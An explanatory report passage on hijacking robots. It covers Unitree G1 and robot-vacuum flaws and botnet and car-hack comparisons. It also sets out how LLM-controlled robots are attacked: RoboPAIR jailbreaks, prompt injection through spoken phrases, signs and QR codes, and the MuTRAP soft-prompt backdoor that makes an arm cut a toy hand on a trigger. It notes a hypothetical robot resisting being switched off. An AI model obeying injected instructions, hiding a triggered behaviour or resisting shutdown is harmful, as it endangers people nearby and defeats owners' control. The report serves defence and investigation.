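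Paganini writes that the attack worked on any G1 within Bluetooth range, a broader claim than the tests support. Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), an article in a Russian computer security magazine, reports that Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots and that they affect firmware versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) says nobody had confirmed whether Unitree's other robots had the same flaws.

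Laflamme's list of possible harms is more modest than IOActive's. An intruder could spy through the camera and microphones, make the robot say obscene things in public, replace its AI models, or steal it by walking it out of the building. He was most worried that an intruder could switch off collision detection. The robot weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms), enough to hurt a child badly if it ran into one.

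Unitree dealt with the cloud problem before Laflamme published. Between 1 July and 6 August 2026, it added a check that the account used to request a key belonged to the robot's owner. This stopped the attack from working as Laflamme had demonstrated it. After that, an intruder needed either an account linked to that robot or a key obtained earlier.

The flaws in the robot itself took longer to fix. When Laflamme published, The Hacker News couldn't find a firmware version that Unitree had confirmed as safe, and several days later Хакер still couldn't tell whether owners had access to the fixes. A later round-up, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), reports, citing Laflamme, that Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it is supposed to block the attack. Laflamme hadn't tested the new version himself, and it can help only owners who install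 it.

### What a G1 does without a hijacker

Part of Mayoral-Vilches's audit of the G1 concerned a different problem, the robot's normal behaviour. He reported that the robot sent sound, images, spatial data and motor readings to outside servers without asking the owner or giving notice. Piacente (2026), in *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad*, writes that the robot sent reports every five minutes.

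Accounts of the audit differ on what data the robot sent. A more cautious account in IEEE Spectrum says the data went to servers in China and "could potentially include" sound, images and spatial information. The difference matters to Jonas and Marta because a regular report on the robot's joints is much less intrusive than a recording of their conversation. In either case, the owner doesn't know what data is leaving the house. But this isn't hijacking, because nobody has taken control of the robot.

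In the other part of the audit, Mayoral-Vilches installed an AI hacking program on the G1 and used it to map the maker's cloud systems and prepare a way into them. He presented this as a counter-attack against a company that was collecting data without consent. A criminal could use the same method against the network of an office or hospital that had let the robot in. In 2017, Cerrudo and Apa had predicted this use of hacked robots. The attack makes little use of the robot's arms and legs, so a hijacked laptop would work nearly as well.

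The audit also found some serious attempts at protection, including two layers of encryption around the robot's configuration files. But Unitree had again used fixed keys, which made it possible to decrypt the files away from the robot. According to Piacente, the company answered the researchers' first message about their findings and then stopped responding.

Mayoral-Vilches founded a robot security company and proposes AI-based defence of the kind his own field develops, which is a reason for caution about that remedy. His commercial interest matters less for the Bluetooth flaws, because Makris, Finisterre and Laflamme also demonstrated them.

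### Flaws in other makers' robots

The concentration on Unitree may be misleading. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers study its robots mainly because they are available and affordable. The G1 that Laflamme hacked costs about $20,000. A maker whose robots independent researchers never obtain could have equally bad security but no reported flaws.

The Vision 60, made by Ghost Robotics, is a rugged four-legged robot for armed forces and security teams. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Spanish researchers found three high-severity flaws in a version of the robot's controller app. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without logging in, watch through its cameras and steer it. Another flaw let an attacker on the local network cut off the real operator and stop them from regaining control. The Spanish advisory on the flaws listed no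 solution.

The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. The security firm VicOne helped build it. Of the 1,134 records the group assessed, 897 described flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network or from nearby, and only 8 described flaws that required touching the hardware. Among the 255 records specific to robots, 167 described flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network with no login and no action by the user. The group judged that the flaws in 81 of the 255 could seriously affect physical safety.

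These figures are counts of flaws, not robots, and they depend on what researchers chose to examine. A network specialist, for example, will mostly find network flaws. The physical danger in the 81 cases is the group's estimate, not a record of injuries. Still, the numbers strongly suggest that remotely exploitable flaws in robots are not limited to one Chinese company.

### Vacuum cleaners in people's homes

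Few people own a humanoid, but millions own a robot vacuum cleaner. Many models carry a camera and a map of the home.

In 2024 strangers took over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American homes. According to press reports, the intruders steered the machines and shouted racist abuse through their loudspeakers. The owners hadn't agreed to any test, and the intruders evidently wanted to frighten them. The harm was real but closer to harassment than to the violence Cerrudo and Apa had feared, partly because a small vacuum cleaner can't do much physical harm.

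In February 2026, an engineer named Sammy Azdoufal accidentally gained access to about 6,700 DJI Romo robot vacuums around the world, including their floor plans, live video and controls. He had been using AI to build an app that would let him steer a Romo with a PlayStation controller. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*, which draws on reporting by The Verge, says this wasn't technically a breach, since DJI's servers had failed to restrict who could see and control what.

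Azdoufal told DJI, which said it was already working on a fix. The company released updates, but some concerns remained, including a way to watch the video without entering the security PIN.

A flaw in Shark's vacuum cleaners potentially affected many more people. Each machine used a digital certificate to identify itself to Shark's cloud service, but some certificates gave far too much access. A researcher who uses the name tokay0 extracted the certificate from a vacuum cleaner he had bought and could use it to send commands through the cloud to other people's machines in the same Amazon server region. Depending on the model, an intruder could watch through the camera, drive the robot, read the map of the home and obtain the Wi-Fi password.

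To test this, tokay0 bought a second, newer vacuum cleaner of a different model and took control of it remotely. Its certificate had the correct limits, but it still accepted commands from the first machine. He concluded that the maker had corrected the certificates on newer machines but left the older ones in use. Badly configured robots in other people's homes therefore exposed owners whose own robots were properly configured.

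The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026) reports that tokay0 counted 1,517,605 serial numbers in one region over 24 hours. The machines behind 673,816 of these, or 44 per cent, sent replies suggesting that they would run commands of this kind. He did not test or take over those machines, so the figure is a count of those probably open to attack in that region. He thought the true number was higher.

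Digital Trends' *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* gives the same figures, rounded, and notes that an attacker first needed physical access to a Shark vacuum cleaner, which it describes as a significant barrier. This would deter a casual prankster, but a determined intruder could buy a vacuum, as tokay0 did.

Shark's maker, SharkNinja, could have discovered the problem itself, because Amazon offers its customers an automatic check for this mistake, which it rates as critical. SharkNinja has since told the press that it has completely addressed the flaw, and tokay0 lists it as fixed on 20 July 2026. The repair was on the company's servers, so owners didn't have to do anything. Modern Robotics & A.I. found no public evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

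### Reporting flaws and paying for them

Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maker privately and wait for a repair before they publish. Some companies pay a reward, called a bug bounty, for such reports. In 2017, Cerrudo and Apa recommended that every robot maker set up a clear channel for reports and name the people responsible for handling them.

Even when a company responds to a report, a fix can take months, as it did at SharkNinja. The company received the details from tokay0 on 11 March 2026 and acknowledged them the next day. On 27 April it told him that his report was under review. On 3 July it promised to give him a completion date within a week. Later that month he published his findings with the flaw still open, and the company fixed it before the end of July. Publication may have sped up the fix, but the company was already working on the problem, so the timing alone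 doesn't prove it.

Unitree responded better to UniBLEed than to UniPwn. In 2025 it stopped answering Makris and Finisterre. In 2026 it repaired the cloud flaw within about two months of Laflamme's report and worked with him to check the fix, and he called the collaboration close to ideal. On 6 August it paid him $4,000 for the Bluetooth attack and $1,000 for the network attack. Modern Robotics & A.I. later put his total at $6,700.

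These aren't large sums for this kind of work. The $5,000 was for about three months of research and equaled a quarter of the robot's price. DJI paid $30,000 in connection with its vacuum cleaners but didn't say which discovery earned the money, so it's hard for other researchers to know what DJI values.

Publishing an unrepaired flaw is risky, because criminals can read the details as well as owners. Makris and Finisterre released a working demonstration while Unitree's firmware was still vulnerable. But if they had kept quiet, the Nottinghamshire police and other users would have gone on using the robots with no public warning, and anyone else who found the flaw could have used it in secret. After two months of silence from Unitree, publishing was probably the better choice, though withholding the demonstration for longer might have made it safer.

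Many robot flaws may never have a confirmed fix. In the Robotic Hacking Community's database, about half of the robot-specific records (127 of 255) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90 per cent for AI software. The real gap could be smaller, because some makers may have fixed flaws without announcing it, but owners can't rely on unconfirmed fixes.

### Why there is no known major attack on a humanoid

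The strongest evidence against alarm about hijacked robots is that criminals do not seem to have attacked humanoids. Surve and colleagues, who compared 39 kinds of attack with 35 defences, wrote in 2025 that "no major, publicly documented cyberattacks" had targeted humanoids. Later reports appear consistent with this. Those on UniPwn and UniBLEed describe demonstrations and name no victims. CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026), a security notice about Laflamme's Bluetooth attack, shows that the flaw is not on the list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

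But the survey wasn't designed to find such attacks. Surve and colleagues searched four academic databases for research published between 2015 and 2025. They found 530 papers, read 150 in full and kept 89. An attack that a company kept private would be unlikely to appear in any of them. Their statement also covers only major, publicly disclosed attacks.

Surve and colleagues didn't take the absence as a sign that humanoids are secure. They used their list to score three of them, Pepper, Digit and the G1 EDU, with results from 39.9 to 79.5 per cent. The scores measure each robot's defences against the listed attacks, weighted by risk, and not how often real intruders have failed.

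Mayoral-Vilches objects that this kind of framework is premature. He says engineers learned to defend other computers by studying real attacks, such as Stuxnet, which changed how they protect industrial control systems, but they have no comparable cases for humanoids. He also argues that taking robots apart reveals flaws that nobody would predict from theory. The UniBLEed attack supports him, since only someone who tested Unitree's servers could have known that they would decrypt a stranger's package. But his objection also applies partly to demonstrations, because they can't show what criminals would choose to do.

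One reason for the lack of attacks is that there have been few humanoids to attack. In 2025 Mayoral-Vilches described the market as almost entirely hypothetical, with even the most successful companies running small numbers of robots in controlled trials. A burglar or blackmailer would gain little from learning to hijack a machine that hardly anyone owns, and could see into far more homes through robot vacuum cleaners.

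Victims may also fail to notice a hijacking. If an intruder used Jonas's robot only to listen, the robot would keep emptying the dishwasher. Even if the intruder made it hit Marta, Jonas might think it had malfunctioned.

A year with no reported attacks would prove little about the risk, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 10,000 humanoids are in use and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being attacked in a given year. There would be one attack a year on average, but the chance of a year with none would be about 37 per cent. If victims noticed and reported only one attack in five, the chance of a year with no reported attacks would be about 82 per cent. With a million humanoids at the same risk and reporting rate, there would be about 100 attacks a year, of which about 20 would be reported.

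## Robots misdirected by words and by tampered AI models

If a robot accepts orders in ordinary language, an attacker can take control of it without breaking into its computer. Speaking near it, holding up a sign or tampering with the AI model that plans its actions may be enough. Researchers have used these methods to make a robot dog behave aggressively and a robot arm cut at a model hand, which a bystander might mistake for rebellion.

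### From a spoken request to a list of steps

Suppose Jonas asks his robot to slice an apple. Software turns his speech into text and sends it to a language model, often on a distant server. The model also needs information about which actions the robot can perform and what is in the room. It returns a plan, a list of steps that each pair an action with an object. In an experiment at Binghamton University in New York State, the steps were to find the apple, pick it up, put it on the cutting board, find the knife, grab the knife and cut the apple. As Popular Science explains, the person giving the order never sees this translation into steps. The robot's other software then calculates how to move the arm for each step.

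Conventional software usually keeps commands separate from data, so a robot vacuum cleaner doesn't act on writing that its camera picks up. A language model receives its maker's instructions, Jonas's request and any writing in the camera image as one stream of input. Training teaches it to give some of these more weight than others, but doesn't firmly separate them. A stranger's words can therefore work as an order, without the stranger needing a password or a software flaw.

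*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of research on robots run by large language models (LLMs), describes three main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, someone words a request so that the model does what its safety training should make it refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker slips instructions into material that the model reads or hears during another task. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in the model beforehand, to be triggered by a chosen signal. The survey also describes models that refuse a harmful order in words but still produce the plan for carrying it out, so a robot might decline an order aloud and then begin to follow it.

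### Talking a robot past its safety training

In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) introduced RoboPAIR, the first automated method for jailbreaking robots. They tested it on a Unitree Go2 robot dog that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a wheeled Jackal research robot that used GPT-4o, and Dolphins, a self-driving model from NVIDIA. The Dolphins test used seven short video clips, not a car.

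The models refused direct harmful orders. RoboPAIR then used one language model to write a disguised request and another to score the answer from 1 to 10 for how fully it complied. A third checked whether the robot could run the resulting code, because chatbot jailbreaks often produce an essay, or code that calls functions the robot doesn't have. RoboPAIR used the scores to rewrite the request, for up to ten rounds.

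Robey and colleagues' attack often had a 100 per cent success rate, on tasks that included making robots collide with people and spy on them. According to Penn Engineering, the researchers' own school, this took only days. The researchers told the robots' makers and leading AI companies before publishing.

The study is now mainly of historical interest, since newer models have replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and may respond differently. RoboPAIR also needs repeated access to the robot's model, which an owner has and a passer-by usually doesn't. If Jonas used it on his own robot, that would be misuse rather than piracy.

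More recently, Fazl Barez (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Oxford, wrote in *AI robots can go rogue* that he and American colleagues had manipulated a range of robots using only text. The robots rejected openly violent orders but complied when the researchers presented the request as fiction. In one trial, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as the best places for an explosive device. Barez was writing for the general public and does not report the number of trials or the success rate, so his article shows that the method can work but not how often.

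He thinks chatbot safety training is poorly suited to robots because the danger of a movement depends on its surroundings. A chatbot can refuse to give anyone a bomb recipe, but a kitchen robot has to be able to pour boiling water. It tilts the kettle the same way whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

### Signs and voices in the room

A passer-by who can't instruct a robot directly may still be able to influence what it sees or hears. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) reports that researchers redirected AI systems by placing misleading text in the systems' surroundings, without hacking the software. Self-driving cars and drones that use cameras may be vulnerable too.

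The team BT6 demonstrated a similar attack on a Unitree Go2 robot dog at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. The robot ran on two versions of Gemini Robotics-ER, Google's AI model for robots. *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, reports that BT6 used only the robot's ordinary camera and microphone. Phrases spoken nearby could make the robot choose more aggressive behaviour. In another test, BT6 showed it a QR code instructing it to run up to a person in certain clothes and jump, and its behaviour changed markedly.

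According to the article's headline, the robot dog attacked a person, but the text mentions no injury and gives no number of trials or success rate. BT6 found a skill in the robot's firmware whose name refers to attacking people, though the name doesn't establish what the skill does. A separate command that turns off obstacle avoidance is more clearly useful to an attacker.

BT6 also reported that earlier words or images could make the robot ignore, delay or reinterpret later orders. If Jonas told such a robot to stop and it carried on because of a sign it had passed in the hall, he would have no way of knowing why.

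Makers can't solve this just by training robots to be more cautious. Steinberg and Gal (2026) found in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* that a few words resembling a safety warning, fed into a robot's audio channel, could make it halt. Wrongly stopping is usually safer than wrongly continuing, but not when the robot is helping someone out of the bath.

### The takeover at GEEKCon

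Accounts of a demonstration at GEEKCon, a hacking competition held in Shanghai in late 2025, differ in how much they claim. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*, a trade news brief, says that attackers seized robots through voice commands or wireless links and that hijacked robots spread the attack to others. Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025), a blog post, says that hackers used speech alone to take full control of a Unitree humanoid costing about 100,000 yuan ($14,200), and that this robot infected another, which had no internet connection, in less than three minutes.

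Stronger sources support the takeover. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, from the Chinese business news service Yicai Global, describes a similar demonstration by Qu Shipei of the security company Darknavy. After about a minute, a Unitree humanoid stopped responding to its controller. Then, under Qu's command, it rushed at the Yicai reporter, swinging its fist.

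An attack through speech is also credible. According to the abstract of *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress (a hacker conference in Germany), the speakers used prompt injection on the AI agent in Unitree's robots and gained root access. Besides producing a bad plan, words in such an attack give the attacker the same control over the robot's computer as a break-in by radio.

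The infection of the offline robot is less certain, because the evidence for it comes from the blog and the trade brief. According to the blog, it happened over NFC, the radio link used in contactless bank cards. NFC normally works over a few centimetres, and the mention of it may be a mistake for Bluetooth, which Laflamme later used to make an attack jump between two G1s.

heise online's *39C3*, a report on the Chaos Communication Congress talk, says that the speakers were from Darknavy and had also altered a robot's firmware so that it punched a test dummy when it heard a codeword. A robot with a change like this could behave normally for months.

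### A backdoor that changes one step

The Binghamton researchers hid a similar trap in the AI model that plans a robot's actions (*MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025). They assumed a setup that robot companies often use to adapt a general language model for a particular job. The company leaves the large model unchanged on a server and trains a small set of extra numbers, called a soft prompt. The robot sends the soft prompt with each request to steer the model towards plans that suit, for example, a kitchen.

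Al Nahian and colleagues tampered only with the soft prompt. They assumed an attacker who supplies the training data or carries out the training, but can't alter the large model or the robot's hardware. Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* quotes team member Adnan Siraj Rakin as saying that many robotics companies don't train their own language models and may use one from a supplier.

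The researchers trained the soft prompt on 5,000 examples of household tasks. They added a trigger word to some requests and paired those requests with a harmful plan. Training minimised the sum of two errors, one for departing from the correct plan when the trigger was absent and one for departing from the harmful plan when it was present, so the robot stayed useful until somebody used the trigger.

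In the laboratory, a robot arm on a Segway base worked at a table with a toy apple, a toy knife and a toy hand. When the request contained the trigger, the first five steps were the same as in the apple-cutting plan, but in the last step the robot cut the toy hand. This was a demonstration, so there is no success rate to report.

Al Nahian and colleagues ran planning tests of the attack on seven openly available models, using VirtualHome, a collection of 2,821 household activities with matching plans. With the trigger present, the attack scored between 97.3 and 100 per cent. The score counts individual steps rather than whole plans, and two of the three target steps, finding and grabbing a knife, are harmless in themselves. Because each plan had three target steps, the steps missing from the 97.3 per cent result could have removed the cutting step from at most 8.1 per cent of plans, so at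 least 91.9 per cent still included cutting the hand.

Without the trigger, the tampered planners almost never produced a harmful step, so Jonas could use such a robot every day and see nothing wrong. In simulations of six household tasks, the five models tested even did slightly better on average after the tampering. Llama-2-7B, for example, rose from 68.8 to 70.7 per cent.

A badly made backdoor can also go off by accident. When the researchers planted ten triggers chosen by older methods, other words set off the harmful plan in up to 71.6 per cent of tests. Their own method cut this to 2.5 per cent, so an innocent person could still occasionally set off the attack.

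The seven models were fairly small, and none was a leading commercial model, because the researchers couldn't tamper with those directly. All the tasks were household ones. An attacker would also have to get the trigger to the robot, for instance by saying it nearby or tricking Jonas into saying it.

### A second model to check the plan

The same group designed *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), a defence in which another language model judges whether a plan is safe. Some plans are dangerous only because of how their steps combine. Throwing away a cardboard box is harmless unless the robot has already put somebody's medicine in it. The judge therefore examines each step in turn. The software first removes objects unrelated to the plan, then records how each step changes the remaining ones. If the judge finds a harmful step, the robot stops.

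To test this, the researchers inserted harmful behaviour into 750 ordinary household plans, drawing on a list of 91 examples, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave. In the harder cases, they scattered the harmful steps among harmless ones. They compared PROTEA with a simpler check in which the judge reads the whole plan at once.

With the simpler check, the six models tested as judges caught between 51 and 96 per cent of the harmful plans, and between 90 and 96 per cent of their alarms were correct. Checking each step helped the three weakest judges catch more harmful plans but did not help the three strongest, which then raised many more false alarms.

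| Judge model | Harmful plans caught, whole plan at once | Correct alarms, whole plan at once | Harmful plans caught, step by step | Correct alarms, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

When Grok-3-mini checked each step, 31 per cent of alarms were false. Some judge models flagged the robot for merely approaching a bin or turning on a second light. These judges were small or older models, so newer ones might do better.

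False alarms would probably make up a larger share of alarms in a real home than in a test, because harmful plans are rare in a home. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge catches 95 per cent of harmful plans and wrongly stops 5 per cent of harmless ones. If half the plans in a test are harmful, 95 per cent of the alarms are correct. If Jonas's robot makes 1,000 plans and only one is harmful, the judge will probably catch that one but will also raise about 50 false alarms. Those false alarms might lead Jonas to turn the judge off before the harmful plan comes up.

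Altaweel and colleagues tested PROTEA by inserting harmful steps into plans, not by using a planner with the MuTRAP backdoor. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that a judge would notice such a planner's order to cut a hand, though a judge might easily do so. PROTEA also depends on the judge being trustworthy. If the judge came from the same supplier as the tampered planner, an attacker might have altered both.

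A robot's plan can pass every check and still end in a collision. Many humanoids could run a safety filter, software that adjusts their movements to keep them from hitting people or objects. *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary, permitted requests could defeat all seven filters tested, in simulation and on a Unitree G1 humanoid.

### When a hijacked robot looks like a rebel

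In the toy-hand demonstration, every motor worked, nobody was steering the arm, and the robot's own planner gave the order to cut the hand. Someone who knew only this could reasonably call it a rebellion, but a person had planted the behaviour during training. Descriptions of these attacks add to the confusion. Barez's title says that robots "go rogue", and Popular Science calls the Binghamton machine a "rogue" robot, but researchers caused the behaviour in both cases.

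Repeatedly reaching for the off switch can reveal that a robot resists being turned off, but not whether the resistance came from a stranger or from the maker's training. If a stranger used a sign to tell the robot to keep away from Jonas's hand, it would dodge him as skilfully as a robot that had learned to protect its score. Distinguishing rebellion from piracy in that situation requires evidence of who or what caused the behaviour.

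People can also make the opposite mistake and blame a hacker when the robot was badly trained. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports that every language model in one study approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. A harmful plan is therefore not proof of tampering, though a maker facing complaints might prefer to blame an unknown intruder.

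A humanoid that flailed on the floor at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026 had probably just malfunctioned, like the one that thrashed while hanging from a support in 2025. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* says the Beijing robot's remote-control connection had reportedly failed.

### What the robot would have to record

To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need a record of each stage between the words and the robot's movement. The attacks can help determine what to record.

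| Record | What it could help establish |
|---|---|
| Original sound and camera images, with times | Whether a voice, sign or code came before the harmful act |
| Everything the planner received as input | Whether a stranger's words reached it alongside Jonas's |
| Who requested each task, and in what order | Whether a visitor's ordinary request led to a collision |
| Exact version of the planner, including its soft prompt | Whether someone had replaced or altered it |
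| Each plan, with the verdict of any checker | When the harmful step first appeared |
| Motor commands and safety-filter corrections | Whether the arm followed the plan |
| Logins, radio connections and software changes | Whether an intruder bypassed the planner |

The robot would have to store these records so that an intruder, even with root access, could add entries but not change old ones. It would also have to keep the original audio, because a transcript might not show whether Jonas or someone at the window was speaking.

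If the plan was to cut the apple but the arm moved toward Marta's hand, the investigator should look for a fault or an intruder in the motor controls. If the plan itself specified the hand, she could compare the robot's planner with a clean copy from the maker by giving both the same inputs. She would need to repeat this many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same request.

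If the robot's planner produces the harmful step but a clean copy does not, somebody has probably altered the planner. If both produce it only when a certain sign is in view, the likely cause is prompt injection. An investigator can also remove words from the request one at a time. If removing a single meaningless word makes the harmful step disappear, she has probably found a backdoor.

This comparison fails if a supplier planted the backdoor before delivery, because the maker's copy would contain it too. Both copies would behave alike, and the harm could look like misalignment. To find out who was responsible, the investigator would need records that Jonas's robot doesn't hold, showing who supplied the training data and who trained the soft prompt.

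Such thorough records would also include Marta's conversations whenever she visited. The robot could limit this by keeping only the last few minutes of recordings and saving them when something goes wrong. But BT6 found that a robot's response to an order can depend on what it saw or heard earlier, so the words that misled it might already have been deleted.

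## Are these risks peculiar to robots or common to all connected devices?

Intruders mostly get into robots the same ways they get into other connected devices, and they have done far more damage through cameras and routers than through robots. Devices differ more in what an intruder can do once inside, which depends on what the machine can see, move and reach. In this respect, a robot vacuum cleaner is more like a web camera than a humanoid robot.

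### Familiar flaws in new machines

Most of the flaws that researchers have found in robots also occur in office computers and other connected devices, and have nothing to do with a robot's moving parts. Unitree built the same encryption keys into its robots, much as makers of cheap cameras and routers gave their devices the same factory password. Other shared flaws include missing logins, poorly protected updates and cloud services that let people reach machines they don't own.

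Afroze, Tu and Hei (2024) write in *Securing the Future*, a review of open questions in robot security, that robots now exchange data over networks "like any other device". For many years, criminals have used ransomware, which locks a machine until the owner pays, on office computers. The review describes demonstrations of ransomware on an industrial robot and on the small humanoid NAO.

A reader commenting on *Hacking Robots* (2017), a short blog post by the security specialist Schneier, asked why anyone treats humanoids differently from a vacuum cleaner, a tractor or an aircraft on autopilot. He argued that all of these machines are controlled by computers, and that all of those computers are hackable. A blog comment carries little authority, but two of the best-known attacks on connected devices, neither of which involved a robot, support his argument.

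### Mirai

From 1 August 2016, the Mirai worm infected home routers, security cameras and similar devices and joined them into a botnet, a group of hijacked machines that one operator controls. According to Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, each infected device contacted random internet addresses to spread the worm. When another device answered, the worm tried 64 well-known combinations of factory-set user name and password. If one worked, the worm reported the device to the operator's servers, which then infected it.

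In the first hours the Mirai botnet doubled in size every 76 minutes, a rate at which one infected device becomes about 65,000 in a little over 20 hours. eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* quotes a consistent count, nearly 65,000 devices in the first 20 hours, from the main study of the outbreak, *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017). The botnet then levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices, peaked at 600,000 in late November and shrank to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

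Mirai's operators used the devices for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send so much traffic to a website or server that it stops working. One attack hit the blog of Brian Krebs, a cybercrime journalist, with 623 gigabits of traffic per second. The company that protected his site withdrew its support, and he had to move the blog. On 21 October 2016, another attack disrupted Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and many people lost access to Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Bursztein thinks the attackers were targeting online gaming services, not these websites.

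A single hijacked camera contributes very little to such an attack. OVH, a French hosting company, reported an attack of about 1 terabit per second from 145,000 devices, or roughly 7 megabits per second each, about what a household uses to stream a film. Antonakakis and colleagues concluded that beginners' techniques could take over enough cheap devices to threaten some of the best-defended targets.

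Some of the harm was accidental. In November 2016 an attempt to infect Deutsche Telekom's routers with a version of Mirai knocked 900,000 of them offline. Daniel Kaye, who wrote that version, said at his trial that he had wanted to control the routers quietly and never meant them to stop working. A criminal who wanted only a humanoid's internet connection might similarly disable the robot by accident, and it could fall on someone.

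Botnets have since grown. In March 2026 the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) announced action against four botnets that had together hijacked more than three million devices, mostly video recorders, web cameras and Wi-Fi routers. Two targeted devices that firewalls normally shield from the internet. Some victims reported losses of tens of thousands of dollars. Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026) puts the largest attack linked to one of these botnets at 31.4 terabits per second, about fifty times the attack on Krebs.

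Mirai itself has many descendants. Cloudflare (2026), a company that shields websites from DDoS attacks, classed 46.5 per cent of the attack data it blocked at network level in the third quarter of 2026 as Mirai traffic. The police action may have helped, but it didn't end the problem. Cloudflare counted 130 attacks of more than 1 terabit per second in the first quarter of the year, 805 in the second and 251 in the third, though not all of these came from hijacked household devices.

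### The Jeep

Mirai caused outages and financial losses, but the Jeep case answers the argument that only robots turn a security flaw into an injury. In July 2015 *Wired* described a test drive in which two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took over a Jeep Cherokee while the journalist Andy Greenberg was driving it. According to *Fiat Chrysler announces recall after hackers gain control of moving car* (Costa-Roberts, 2015), the researchers were in a basement miles away. They controlled the air conditioning and radio, tracked the car's position and disabled its transmission. In some circumstances they could also steer the car and disable its brakes.

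Miller and Valasek got in through the Jeep's touch-screen entertainment system. A modern car contains many small computers, for parts such as the brakes, steering and airbags, which exchange messages over an internal network. This let them get from the touch screen to the computers that control driving. Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* reports that the Jeep ended up in a ditch after they shut down its brakes. In 2013 they had manipulated a Toyota and a Ford by plugging a laptop into them, but carmakers dismissed that work because it required physical access.

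Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles, though Security Affairs' *Chrysler Recalls 1.4 Million Vehicles After Jeep Cherokee PoC Hack* notes that Miller and Valasek had estimated that at most 400,000 were vulnerable. The company said the attack had required extensive technical knowledge and "prolonged physical access" to a vehicle. The attack itself ran over a mobile phone network, though the company's description may be fair to the preparation. Fiat Chrysler knew of no other case on the road.

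CERT/CC, an American centre that publishes security advisories, warned that an attacker could cause "serious or fatal injury" and that the vehicles' safety systems would reduce but not remove the danger. A person was driving the Jeep, so it wasn't a robot by ISO's definition, which shows that physical danger from hacking is not peculiar to robots.

### Whether ordinary security practice is enough

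If the flaws are old, remedies for them may already exist. Vermeer and colleagues concede that existing security practices could reduce the risks if properly applied. Those practices cover cyber-physical systems in general, including factory equipment and power plants, but makers who give every robot the same key are not applying them.

Vermeer and colleagues make an exception for the robots that worry them most, agile ones run by artificial general intelligence. They think these robots could make a whole country vulnerable, because an attacker could use many of them for almost any physical task. This exception rests on a forecast, since no such robot exists yet.

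Afroze and colleagues are more doubtful about existing remedies. They write that securing each component doesn't secure the whole machine, because components interact in subtle ways, and that protections designed for general computers may not work on robot networks. For example, an administrator who finds an intruder in an office server can unplug it at once, but cutting power to Jonas's humanoid while it carries a pan of boiling water past Marta could injure her. A half-second delay caused by a virus scan is a nuisance on a laptop but might make a walking robot fall.

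The two views are compatible, because RAND is writing about cyber-physical systems, while Afroze and colleagues are writing about general computers. People who protect a chemical plant already know that they can't always shut everything down instantly. But Jonas doesn't have the trained operators and fence that a plant has.

### What a robot body changes

Mayoral-Vilches gives five reasons why securing humanoids is a distinct challenge. Humanoids can cause physical harm, carry many kinds of sensor, stay connected to cloud services, make decisions with AI that an attacker can mislead, and use parts and software from many suppliers. None of these features is unique to humanoids. A phone has several sensors, a permanent connection and a complicated supply chain, and a self-driving car has all five features. His list is better evidence that humanoids combine many risks than that they create a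 new one.

In *Robot hazards*, Kirschgens, Ugarte, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2018) concentrate on physical harm. They argue that the direct damage from hacking a personal computer is usually virtual, whereas a hacked robot can hurt people and break things. They also point out that many robots have an outer network, which the owner uses and which typically has some protection, and an inner one, which links sensors and motors and often has none. Anyone who reaches an unprotected inner network can disrupt the robot's movements.

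A security failure becomes a safety failure when an intruder can switch off a robot's speed limits and collision detection, as Laflamme feared with the G1, even if those protections work perfectly in every accident the maker foresaw. The Jeep had a similar weakness, because an intruder could reach its brakes through its touch screen. A factory robot usually also has a fence, which no software can remove, but a household robot has to work within reach of people.

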